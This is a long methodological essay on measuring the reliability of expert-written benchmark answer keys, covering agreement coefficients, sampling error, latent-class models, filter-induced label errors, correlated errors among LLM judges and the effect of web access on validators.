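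A drawback of kappa is that it depends on how common flaws are as well as on how good the reviewers are. Two reviewers who each classify 90% of sound items and 90% of flawed items correctly, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 82% of items whatever the share of flawed items. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if 50% of the items are flawed, 0.39 if 10% are and 0.25 if 5% are. If an organiser removed most of the flawed items and the same two people repeated the audit, kappa would fall even though the reviewers were as careful as before and the benchmark was better. Comparing kappas between benchmarks with different flaw rates is therefore risky.

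The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts, from which anyone can calculate any of these coefficients, as well as a separate agreement rate for each verdict. In the example, the reviewers issued 20 flags in total, and 6 of those were on items that both had flagged, so agreement on flaws is 30%. Of their 180 approvals, 166 were on items that both approved, so agreement on soundness is 92%. These two percentages are easier to understand than either coefficient, and they show that the low agreement is on flaws.

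### What hard questions do to the formulas

Statisticians devised these coefficients mostly for a few people sorting many cases into a few fixed categories. Hard benchmarks differ from this in several ways.

A physicist can't judge questions about bird anatomy, so different people review different items. Gwet (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design on the Analysis of Nominal-Scale...*, notes that Cohen's formula can still be applied, but that calling the result Cohen's kappa is an abuse of language, because the formula assumes that the same two raters judge every item. A low value might mean that the items are unclear, or that the organiser happened to pair strict reviewers with lenient ones. With only two or three reviewers per item, there is little chance of telling which explanation is right for any single question.

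Free-form answers need an *equivalence rule*, which states when two answers count as the same. Suppose three physicists give the boiling point in La Paz as 88 °C, 190 °F and 87 °C. Under a strict rule, no two answers match. If the rule allows unit conversion, one pair matches, and if it also allows a difference of one degree, all three pairs match. Organisers should fix the rule before they look at the answers, because otherwise they could choose the rule that gives the agreement rate they want.

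Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit for near misses. For one set of ratings by four observers, alpha is 0.74 if only identical values count as agreement and 0.85 if small numerical differences count as small disagreements. Partial credit works when every item uses the same scale, such as a quality score from 1 to 5, but it makes little sense when one answer is a temperature and the next is a number of tendons.

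Two experts who independently work out a seven-digit number will almost never match by chance, so *p*ₑ is close to zero and the correction changes almost nothing. The correction matters more when the organiser replaces the answers with verdicts such as "matches the key" or "does not match", because there are only two categories and one may be much more common. The same data can therefore produce quite different coefficients depending on whether the organiser compares answers or verdicts.

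Some validators will also reply that they cannot judge an item. Alpha can still be calculated, because it leaves out any item with only one judgment and uses the pairs that remain. But people decline to judge hard items more often than easy ones, so dropping these responses means measuring agreement on an easier set of questions. In *Tampered ML*, 14 of the 210 responses were "unclear". Counting them as failures to match the key gives an agreement rate of 59%, and leaving them out gives the 63% used above. The gap would be much wider on a benchmark where a third of the validators felt unable to judge the questions. Publishing the number of such responses is easy and lets readers calculate agreement both ways.

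### Sampling error

Auditors usually check a sample of items, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* independent items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For HLE's expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, with 300 audited items, the standard error is √(0.154 × 0.846 / 300) = 0.021, so the margin is about 4 percentage points and the interval runs from 11.3% to 19.5%. With the 200 items that the journal article reports, the margin is 5 points. Because 300 items are a sizeable part of HLE's 2,500, the larger audit's margin can be corrected for this, but it narrows only from 4.1 to 3.8 points.

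This formula fails for small samples with rates close to zero. If reviewers object to none of 30 items, it gives a margin of error of zero, although 30 items are too few to establish that the true rate is zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to 11% for the same data.

Agreement coefficients can have wide margins of error. For the two reviewers who share 3 of their 10 flags, the standard error of kappa is 0.14, so the 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.50, which includes both no agreement beyond chance and a moderate amount. Narrowing the margin to ±0.1 would take nearly 800 items, more than GPQA or FrontierMath contains. AC1 has a narrower interval, from 0.74 to 0.92, but it measures something less useful.

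Even specialists have had difficulty calculating standard errors for kappa. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) found that the published formulas were wrong and seemed to overestimate the standard errors. Ten years later, in *Large sample variance of kappa in the case of different sets of raters*, Fleiss, Nee and Landis (1979) reported that the published formulas for cases where different people judge different items, as is typical of hard benchmarks, were also wrong.

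That arrangement adds uncertainty. According to Gwet, when each item goes to a randomly chosen pair of reviewers, the variance of the coefficient equals the variance if every reviewer judged every item, plus a term for how much an item's result changes between pairs. A similar problem affects simple error rates. Suppose ten auditors check 30 items each, and some are stricter than others, so that verdicts by the same auditor have a correlation of 0.05. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, which would increase HLE's margin from 4 points to more than 6.

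None of these margins of error accounts for reviewers' mistakes. If most physicists forget that boiling point depends on altitude, auditing ten times as many boiling-point questions gives a more precise estimate of how often physicists object, but that rate may still be far from the share of answer keys that are wrong.

### Where "substantial" and "almost perfect" come from

Many papers describe an agreement coefficient with a word, usually from the scale in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wanted consistent names while discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis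 to 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients in New Orleans. The kappas were 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on the scale. Landis and Koch did not derive the boundaries from data or theory, and described them as "clearly arbitrary".

Gwet objects that researchers apply the labels as though the coefficient were exact. A kappa of 0.67 is labelled "substantial", but if its standard error is 0.15, the probability that the true value is in that band or higher is only about two thirds. Gwet proposes choosing the highest label that the true value reaches with 95% probability, which here is "moderate". With a standard error of 0.04, the same kappa would qualify as "substantial".

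The label for a level of agreement depends on both the coefficient and the rule used to assign the label. For the two reviewers with 3 shared flags, the same 100 pairs of verdicts show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Under Gwet's stricter rule, the kappa label drops to "poor" and the AC1 label to "substantial". A researcher who chose the coefficient and the rule after seeing the results could pick from four of the six labels.

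Another response is to compare people's agreement with the agreement experts reach on the same task. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations on several aspects of empathy. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across aspects. They agreed well on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, which they could see from the questions in it, and poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of those experiences. Because the verbal labels for levels of agreement were arbitrary, Kumar and colleagues took the experts' median kappa of 0.58 as the threshold for high agreement and judged language models and crowdworkers against it. This is sensible for deciding whether a cheaper annotator can replace an expert, but less useful for an answer key,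 where the experts' own reliability is in doubt and nobody more expert is available to set the standard.

Terms such as "moderate" also don't show whether agreement was measured before or after the experts conferred. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025), a position paper on annotation in education, describes a study by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts independently relabelled examples where language models had disputed the original label. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.486 ("moderate"). After they discussed every disagreement, it rose to 0.851 ("almost perfect"). The discussion may well have improved the labels, as Thomas and colleagues believe. But readers normally take kappa as an indication of how far two other experts would agree if they worked alone, and the second figure does not predict that.

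### What benchmarks publish

Nobody seems to have counted how many expert-level benchmarks publish no agreement statistic. Some review procedures rule out a useful one. The physics audit had a single reviewer per problem, and *FrontierScience* kept only questions with full agreement. The best-known figures for GPQA and HLE are plain percentages. *Tampered ML* goes further than most by giving a confidence interval for its share of valid items.

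Raters can have a high rate of agreement by chance when they pass nearly every item. *EPIQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of epidemiology questions that a language model generated from research articles. Three doctoral students in computer science with biomedical training rated 120 of the questions as poor, acceptable or good on several criteria. They gave identical ratings in 47.5% to 68.8% of cases, depending on the part of the benchmark. Agreement rose above 91% when Wei and colleagues merged "acceptable" and "good". Two people who each rated a random 5% of questions as poor would agree on 90.5% of them by chance. The main text gives no chance-corrected coefficient to help readers judge how far the students' agreement exceeds chance. It gives confidence intervals for the language models' scores but not for the agreement rates, which come from only 40 questions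 in each part.

A professor of biostatistics and epidemiology also rated 30 of the questions without seeing the students' scores, and agreed with their majority verdict in at least 96% of cases. This is better evidence because it compares the students with a specialist, though most of these questions also passed.

At the other extreme, some papers give a coefficient and little else. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates multiple-choice questions, and reports that Fleiss' kappa among its expert annotators "consistently exceeded 0.82 in all domains". It gives no exact values or confidence intervals. The experts both answered questions and flagged faulty ones, and the paper does not make clear which of these judgments the kappa describes. This matters because flags were rare. On one criterion for the easier biology set, experts raised 4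 flags in 100 questions. If two reviewers each flag 4 questions out of 100 and share 3 of them, they agree on 98% of the questions but have a kappa of only 0.74. To exceed 0.82, they would have to flag exactly the same four. A kappa that high would be remarkable for the experts' flags, but much less surprising for their answers, which were right about 90% of the time or more.

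## From agreement to the share of correct answers

GPQA's validators matched the answer key on 65% of questions, but the share of wrong answers in the key could be below or above the remaining 35%. Experts miss correct answers to hard questions, so some of the mismatches are their own errors. They also match wrong answers, either by luck or because they make the same mistake as the question's writer. Any estimate of how many of the key's answers are right has to allow for both.

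### One equation, three unknowns

Let *q* be the share of sound items, *a* the chance that an expert matches the key on a sound item, and *b* the chance that an expert matches the key on an unsound one. Agreement with the key is then

*A* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*A* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

The organiser observes only *A*. With *A* = 0.65, the answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the validators:

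| Assumption | *a* | *b* | Share of sound items, *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators never err and never match an unsound key | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| They never err on sound items, but match unsound keys as often as a guesser would | 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| They never err on sound items, but often share the writer's mistake | 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| They miss about a fifth of sound items and match unsound keys as often as a guesser would | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
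| They miss 35% of sound items | 0.65 | anything lower | 1.00 |

"Up to 35% wrong" would therefore be a strict upper limit only if experts never matched an unsound key. If they match a quarter of the unsound keys, as many as 47% of the items could be unsound. Every item could also be sound, with validators' mistakes causing all the mismatches. The fourth row applies the formula assuming that the share of sound items equals GPQA's post-hoc agreement of 74%.

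The value of *b* depends on what is wrong with the items. Badly worded items raise *b* if an expert can still pick out the keyed option, as a physicist could with GPQA's question about a quantum channel. If the key is wrong and the validator knows the subject, *b* is close to zero. Unless the experts share a misconception, *b* is also low for free-form answers, because people seldom match those by luck.

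Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Some ill people test negative and some healthy people test positive, so according to *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), the share of positive results is a bad estimate of the share of people who are ill. The usual correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is the formula above with illness in place of soundness. In a review of such methods, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988), Walter and Irwig note that the result can occasionally be negative. It can also exceed 1. For GPQA, assuming *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.25 gives *q* = 1.14, which suggests that the validators were better than assumed.

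Dividing by *a* − *b* also magnifies sampling error. With 400 validator answers, an agreement rate of 65% has a 95% margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. If *a* is exactly 0.79 and *b* is exactly 0.25, the margin on *q* is 8.7 points. If *a* were actually 0.74, *q* would rise from 0.74 to 0.82, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not reveal the error.

### What a second match adds

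Organisers can raise the share of sound questions by keeping only those that two independent validators both match. With the values in the fourth row of the table, 740 of every 1,000 questions are sound. Both validators match 62% of these (0.79²), or 462, and 6.25% of the 260 unsound questions (0.25²), or 16. Filtering therefore raises the sound share from 74% to about 97%, but discards 278 sound questions.

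The gain is smaller if validators share misconceptions. If both validators match an unsound key 15% of the time, perhaps because they forget the altitude of La Paz as the question writer did, 39 unsound items pass the filter and the filtered set is about 92% sound. A set the size of GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, would then contain about 15 unsound questions instead of about 7.

Diamond also includes questions where one expert matched the answer key and the other missed it but conceded the mistake. On the same assumptions, 72% of questions with one match and one miss are sound, slightly below the share before anyone answered them. Nearly all the evidence that the key is right for these questions therefore comes from the concession.

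### Filtering for questions that models fail

HLE's filter keeps questions that models fail. This favors questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct response to one of them counts as a failure.

Imagine that 5% of submissions have wrong keys, and that the models fail 95% of those and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, about 48 of the 50 with wrong keys survive, along with about 143 of the 950 sound ones. Wrong keys now make up 25% of the set. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes the general rule as

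*θ* = *πc* / *f*

where *π* is the error rate before filtering, *c* is the share of wrongly keyed items that survive, *f* is the share of all items that survive, and *θ* is the error rate among the survivors. In the example, 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.19 = 0.25.

Better models make the problem worse if writers keep submitting the same kind of question:

| Share of sound items that models fail | Share of all submissions that survive | Wrong keys among survivors |
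|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 9% |
| 15% | 19% | 25% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 83% |

About 13,000 questions survived from HLE's 70,000 logged attempts, or 19%. At that rate, if 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys, these could make up 15% of the surviving questions. This is not an estimate for the finished benchmark, because contributors may have tried several versions of a question and reviewers later rejected most of the survivors.

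Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels. People had relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could run different filters over them and count the wrong labels among the images each one kept. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, which were about a quarter of the total, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled and showed a single kind of object, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark hopes to collect.

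A filter can raise the share of wrong labels even if it removes most of them. The share rose here because, by Guo's rule, about 21% of the mislabelled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

ImageNet-A and AdVQA are exceptions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, but one annotator who labelled a sample without seeing model outputs put its error rate at 10%, no higher than ImageNet's. The classifier could choose among only 200 classes, which considerably weakened the filter's effect in Guo's simulation, and people then picked out the clear images by hand. AdVQA consists of questions about pictures that models had answered incorrectly. Annotators disputed 10.5% of its answers, compared with 19.2% in an unfiltered set. Guo had expected more disputes and suggests that the result may be explained by the builders'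 removal of invalid questions. Careful human review after filtering can apparently offset much of the filter's effect.

In Guo's comparison, the strictest filter found wrong labels about as well as ranking labels by how little confidence the classifiers had in them, a standard way to look for errors. Expert questions differ from photographs, but the arithmetic is the same, and there is some evidence of the effect in physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* attributed 63% of the error cases it audited to faults in the benchmarks, such as wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions. Organisers with limited reviewing time should therefore spend much of it on the questions that every model fails.

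### Estimating experts' accuracy without the right answers

An organiser needs values for *a* and *b* to use the formula for *q*, but measuring them directly requires knowing which items are sound. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when no test for a disease is definitive. They use *latent-class models* to estimate both each patient's true condition and the accuracy of the tests from the pattern of results.

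Estimating reviewers' error rates from their verdicts alone requires at least three reviewers, unless the researcher assumes some of the values. If two reviewers each flag or approve every item, there are four combinations of verdicts. Their shares add up to 100%, so the data provide only three free numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of flawed items and, for each reviewer, the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed flaws. Three numbers can't determine five unknowns, however many items are reviewed. Three reviewers produce eight combinations, which give seven free numbers for seven unknowns. Walter and Irwig show that *R* reviewers give 2^*R* − 1 free numbers for 2*R* + 1 unknowns. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data could in principle determine a single solution.

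Here are three imaginary benchmarks whose validators are all equally skilled and answer independently:

| *q* | *a* | *b* | One given validator matches | Two both match | Three all match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 65% | 48% | 39% |
| 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 65% | 48% | 37% |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 65% | 48% | 36% |

With two validators, nobody could tell a benchmark that is 50% sound from one that is 85% sound. A third validator separates them, but only by one or two percentage points at each step. With 448 questions, the size of GPQA's main set, the sampling margin on the last column is more than four points. An organiser could therefore pay for a third validator on every question and still not know which of these benchmarks they had.

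In data that Walter and Irwig analyzed, three radiologists checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and at least two saw it in 76, or 4.5%. The latent-class estimate of the true rate was 5.4%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 10%. By the model's estimate, the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases. Treating the majority verdict as the truth would have given lower rates of 15%, 25% and 16%, because it leaves out cases that two or more of them missed. Reviewers looking for rare flaws in a benchmark face much the same problem, usually with far fewer items.

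### The Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter models

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) extended the idea to any number of categories. The model assumes that each item has one true answer and gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that person gives each possible answer when a particular answer is true. It also assumes that annotators' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed.

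The calculation can start by taking the majority answer to each item as provisionally true and estimating each annotator's confusion matrix from those answers. It then uses the matrices to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody understood under what conditions the model was identifiable when Dawid and Skene proposed it. Later researchers proved that it can be, using statistics on three annotators at a time.

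A full confusion matrix makes sense for diagnoses but not for multiple-choice questions, where option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next. A simpler version gives each person a single accuracy and spreads their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The question writer can then be treated as one of the three annotators, and the writer's accuracy is the share of answer keys that are correct.

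With four options, correct both agreement and accuracy for chance by subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.75. In this version of the model, the corrected agreement between two people equals the product of their corrected accuracies. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the corrected agreement of the two validators with the writer, and *k*₁₂ is their corrected agreement with each other, the writer's corrected accuracy is

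√(*k*₁*k*₂ / *k*₁₂).

If both validators match the writer on 65% of questions, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are 0.53. Under the model, an estimated 94% of the keys are then right if the validators choose the same option as each other on 50% of questions, 88% if they do so on 55%, and 80% if they do so on 65%. When validators agree with the writer more than with each other, this is evidence that the writer knows more than they do. An organiser can calculate how often validators agree with each other whenever two of them answer the same version of a question, and this figure is well worth publishing alongside their agreement with the key.

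*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two raters. The method applies the same two tests to two populations with different disease rates. Each population supplies three independent numbers, and the resulting six match the number of unknowns: two error rates for each test and one disease rate for each population. The paper's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The estimated disease rates were 2.7% and 71.7%, and the tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In a separate study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the same tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

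For a benchmark, the two populations could be questions from experienced writers and questions from newcomers, with the same two reviewers checking both. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a veterinary study that uses the method, lists the conditions: the disease rates must differ, the tests must perform equally well in both populations, and their errors must be independent. Equal performance is doubtful here because newcomers may write more confusing questions, and reviewers would probably make more mistakes on those. The model would then wrongly count some of those mistakes as a difference in the questions.

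Even when all the conditions hold, the equations have a second solution in which the healthy and the ill are swapped and the tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. An organiser must make a similar assumption about experts, which is reasonable for most subjects but less certain for a question where most of the field holds an outdated view.

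These models also cannot represent a question with two defensible answers. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the Dawid–Skene model on data where people legitimately disagreed about what was unsafe, and found that it treated the minority's view as incompetence. On a hard benchmark, it would likewise underrate a validator who noticed an ambiguity the others missed.

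### When annotators share mistakes

The assumption of independent errors matters most and is the hardest to defend. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misjudge the same patients. These clinicians then agree more often than their accuracy warrants, so the model underestimates how often they are wrong. The model may also make a colleague whose errors are independent look less skilled. In the X-ray data, one radiologist appeared less accurate than the other two, but Walter and Irwig point out that those two may have shared errors.

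When experts make the same mistakes, their agreement can substantially overstate the share of correct answers in a key. Suppose 10% of the four-option questions in a benchmark contain a trap that leads the writer and both validators to the same wrong answer. On the other questions, each of the three is independently right 85% of the time. Then only 76.5% of the keyed answers are right. Each pair of experts agrees on about 76% of all questions, and the square-root formula gives an estimate of 87% for the share of keyed answers that are right.

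With three raters, the data supply no more numbers than there are unknowns, so independence can't be tested. Four raters supply fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, leaving six to test it, though Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss a real problem. Statisticians have also built models that allow for shared errors, but these add unknowns and require a decision about which raters are likely to err together. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the results but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect. Scoring validators against the writer's key treats the writer as perfect, so a latent-class estimate may be worth calculating despite its faults.

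Researchers have measured shared errors more thoroughly in language models, which some organisers now use to check answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. They summarise the overlap with an *effective sample size*,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five. Another panel, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), had nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

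Better models did not make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate, and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three judges had an effective sample size of only 1.4 independent judges, but effective sample size does not measure how often a majority vote is right. Their majority was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten weaker judges when ties counted as wrong. An organiser should want judges who are accurate and who make different errors, but may have to trade one for the other.

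Shared errors are most dangerous when a majority vote decides the answer key. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports a problem about effective gravity on which 27 model runs returned the same wrong value, and another on which 21 runs left out the same term. A vote across models would have put these errors in the key, which is one reason the benchmark takes its answers from printed textbooks where it can.

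Agreement between models can be a misleading measure of their reliability. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) examined whether later astronomy papers had answered, partly addressed or ignored a set of research questions. Two human raters (a non-expert and a professional annotation team) and five models labelled the same 90 items. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.17 with each other. Two leading models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 items, for a kappa of 0.60, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professionals. Checking these two models only against each other would therefore have given a reliability estimate about three times as high as checking them against the professionals.

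This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because there was no known right answer to compare them with. Mao blames the labels, which left raters to decide what counted as substantially answering a question. The human figure also comes from a single pair of raters. One of them was a non-expert and the first author of a submission whose computer-generated questions were among those tested. Some of the agreement between models also meant little, since the pair with the highest kappa, 0.71, were two older models that hardly ever used one of the four labels. The study gives good reason not to accept agreement between models as proof that an answer key is correct, but it is weaker evidence about experts answering questions with definite answers.

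### Testing experts on known answers

Organisers can avoid many of these assumptions by mixing in test items whose answer keys they already know to be right or wrong. If validators match 80% of the keys known to be right and 20% of those deliberately made wrong, then *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.20, and an agreement rate of 65% implies that 75% of the items have correct keys. This works only if the deliberate errors are about as hard to notice as real ones.

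In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used hidden tests of this kind when building a benchmark of claims from AI-written research reports. In a pilot, they found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. For the main study, they recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant area. Each student proposed research questions, chose three of the resulting reports to check, and had to pass the hidden tests to receive full payment.

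Huang and colleagues had planted an error, such as a false attribution or a reversed cause and effect, in 120 of the 143 test claims and had checked that the rest were supported. The experts judged only 60.8% of all the claims correctly. When they later saw how the claims had been made, they confirmed the intended verdict for 99.3% of them, so faulty test claims do not explain the low score.

This is strong evidence that specialists miss errors in their own fields, but it does not mean that 39% of ordinary expert labels are wrong. Most of the test claims contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. With a score of 87 out of 143, the experts must have caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the supported claims they accepted. About 27% of the benchmark's other claims were unsupported. If the experts accepted every supported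 claim and caught 53% of the errors, they would label about 87% of a set with that mix correctly. The figure would be lower if natural errors were harder to spot than planted ones.

Accuracy rose to 90.9% after the experts had reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three AI systems in turn, each stronger than the last. The first-round results show why this helped. The experts had been wrong on 56 claims and the AI system on 39. Both had been wrong on 16, close to the 15 expected if their errors were independent. The experts corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes that only they had made, but none of the 16 they shared with the AI system. They adopted its wrong verdict on 4 of the 23 claims where only it had been wrong.

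## How web access changes annotators' accuracy

To estimate how many items in a benchmark are sound, an organiser needs to know how often expert validators match the answer key on sound items (*a*) and on unsound ones (*b*). Both rates depend on what the validators may look up. Suppose 90% of the items are sound, *b* is 0.25 with or without web access, and web access raises *a* from 0.70 to 0.80. Agreement with the key then rises from 65.5% to 74.5%, although the benchmark is the same. An organiser who measured *a* without web access and applied it to answers given with web access would get an impossible estimate of 110% sound items.

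Organisers give expert validators web access to help them answer questions, for example by checking a constant or finding an old paper. They also give it to skilled non-experts, to find out whether a question can be looked up. Organisers want the experts to score highly, but a question that non-experts also answer well is a candidate for removal. If a historian can find the boiling point of water in La Paz online, that is weak evidence that the answer key is correct, but the question mostly tests whether people can use a search engine.

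Measuring how much web access helps experts requires comparing experts who have it with experts who don't, whereas testing whether a question is Google-proof only requires measuring how well non-experts do with web access. The two best-known figures come from tests in which everyone had web access.

### Web scores without a control group

GPQA's skilled non-experts could use any website but no chatbots. They averaged more than half an hour per question and chose the keyed answer 34% of the time. After the usual correction for guessing, this suggests they knew or found the answers to about 12% of the questions, since (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12.

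The 34% score supports the description of GPQA as Google-proof, but it doesn't show how much the web helped, because no comparable group answered closed-book. A chemist can often rule out an option in a biology question from general knowledge. If similar annotators would have scored 25% from memory, the web added 9 percentage points, and if 30%, it added 4. They might even have scored 36%, in which case half an hour of searching slightly lowered their accuracy.

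The other figure comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped to develop the test. Its article *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the developers removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Virologists with internet access then answered questions that the developers had matched to their declared specialties, and they averaged 22.1%.

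The 22.1% score on the VCT is lower than the 34% on GPQA, but the scoring was much stricter. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions for expert baselines on a group of benchmarks that includes the VCT. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They had to pick out all the correct statements from a list of 4 to 10. Marking each statement at random would give the right answer to 6% of questions with four statements and 0.1% of those with ten. If errors on different statements were independent, an expert would need to judge about 69% of statements correctly to get 22% of four-statement questions right, and about 86% to do the same on ten-statement questions. A virologist who scored 22.1% may therefore know a good deal about most of the questions.

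VCT has no closed-book figure to compare with its web-access figure either. Its developers removed the questions that non-experts could look up, leaving those on which the web is least useful, so experts would probably gain less from the web on the 322 remaining questions than on the 500 or so submissions.

Zhang and colleagues compared two conditions, but both groups could search the web. Novices who also had language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The experiment therefore doesn't show how much web search improves on answering from memory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, requires developers who publish a human baseline to state how much time people had and what resources they could use. The GPQA and VCT figures meet this requirement, but readers still can't tell from them how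 much the web helped.

### Comparisons with and without the web

Medicine offers the closest comparison for hard questions. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, gave 20 general internists 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, and each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without tools or reference works. One of them, chosen at random, then revised their list using search engines and standard medical references. The other revised theirs with a language model and could also search. Revision took about seven minutes in both groups.

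The correct diagnosis appeared on 33.6% of the unaided lists, 44.5% of the lists revised after searching and 51.8% of those revised with the language model. A benchmark usually accepts only one answer, so the accuracy of the top diagnosis is more relevant here. It was correct in 15.9% of cases before assistance, 24.3% after searching and 25.2% after using the language model. By this measure, searching helped almost as much as the language model did.

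These gains of 8 to 11 points probably overstate the effect of searching, because the search group happened to start with better lists. Specialists found the correct diagnosis on 37% of the search group's initial lists, compared with 29% of the other group's, and the gain from 37% is only 7 or 8 points. Searching added the correct diagnosis to 37 lists, or 12% of the cases, so about a dozen others must have lost it. Nobody revised a list without tools, so part of the gain may also come from a second look at the case.

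The internists were somewhere between expert validators and skilled non-experts, since nearly half the cases belonged to other specialties. A gain of 7 or 8 points from web search is a reasonable first guess for a validator working slightly outside their field. That may be too high, because the journal had already published the solutions and a lucky search could have found the case itself.

University exams show larger gains on easier questions. The medical school at Imperial College London held its second-year exam closed-book in 2019 but, because of the pandemic, let students take the 2020 exam at home with free use of the internet. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) reports that the mean score rose from 72.1% among 320 students to 85.7% among 337, a rise of about 1.4 standard deviations. Students had about a minute per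 question. But the two exams shared only 16 of their 128 questions, and nobody supervised the second one, so students may have helped one another. When the school made the same change to its final-year exam, the median mark stayed the same.

*STEM exam performance* (Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues, 2024) combined eight studies of university exams, including this one. Scores were 5.9 points higher on average in open-book exams (95% interval 2.8 to 9.0), but the results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor estimate for any particular exam. In the studies with a more controlled design, the difference was 3.8 points.

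A randomised trial avoids the problem of comparing different students on different questions. In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) had 825 physicians take the same certification exam either closed-book or with UpToDate, a clinical reference work, and with either normal or extra time. Physicians with UpToDate spent 110 seconds per question, compared with 79 for the others. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which ran the trial, said in its statement on the results that it expected open-book access to have little effect on the pass rate (ABIM, 2017). Scores may still have risen, since physicians who would have passed anyway could have gained several points. The trial also tested a single trustworthy reference work, which is safer to rely on than the open web.

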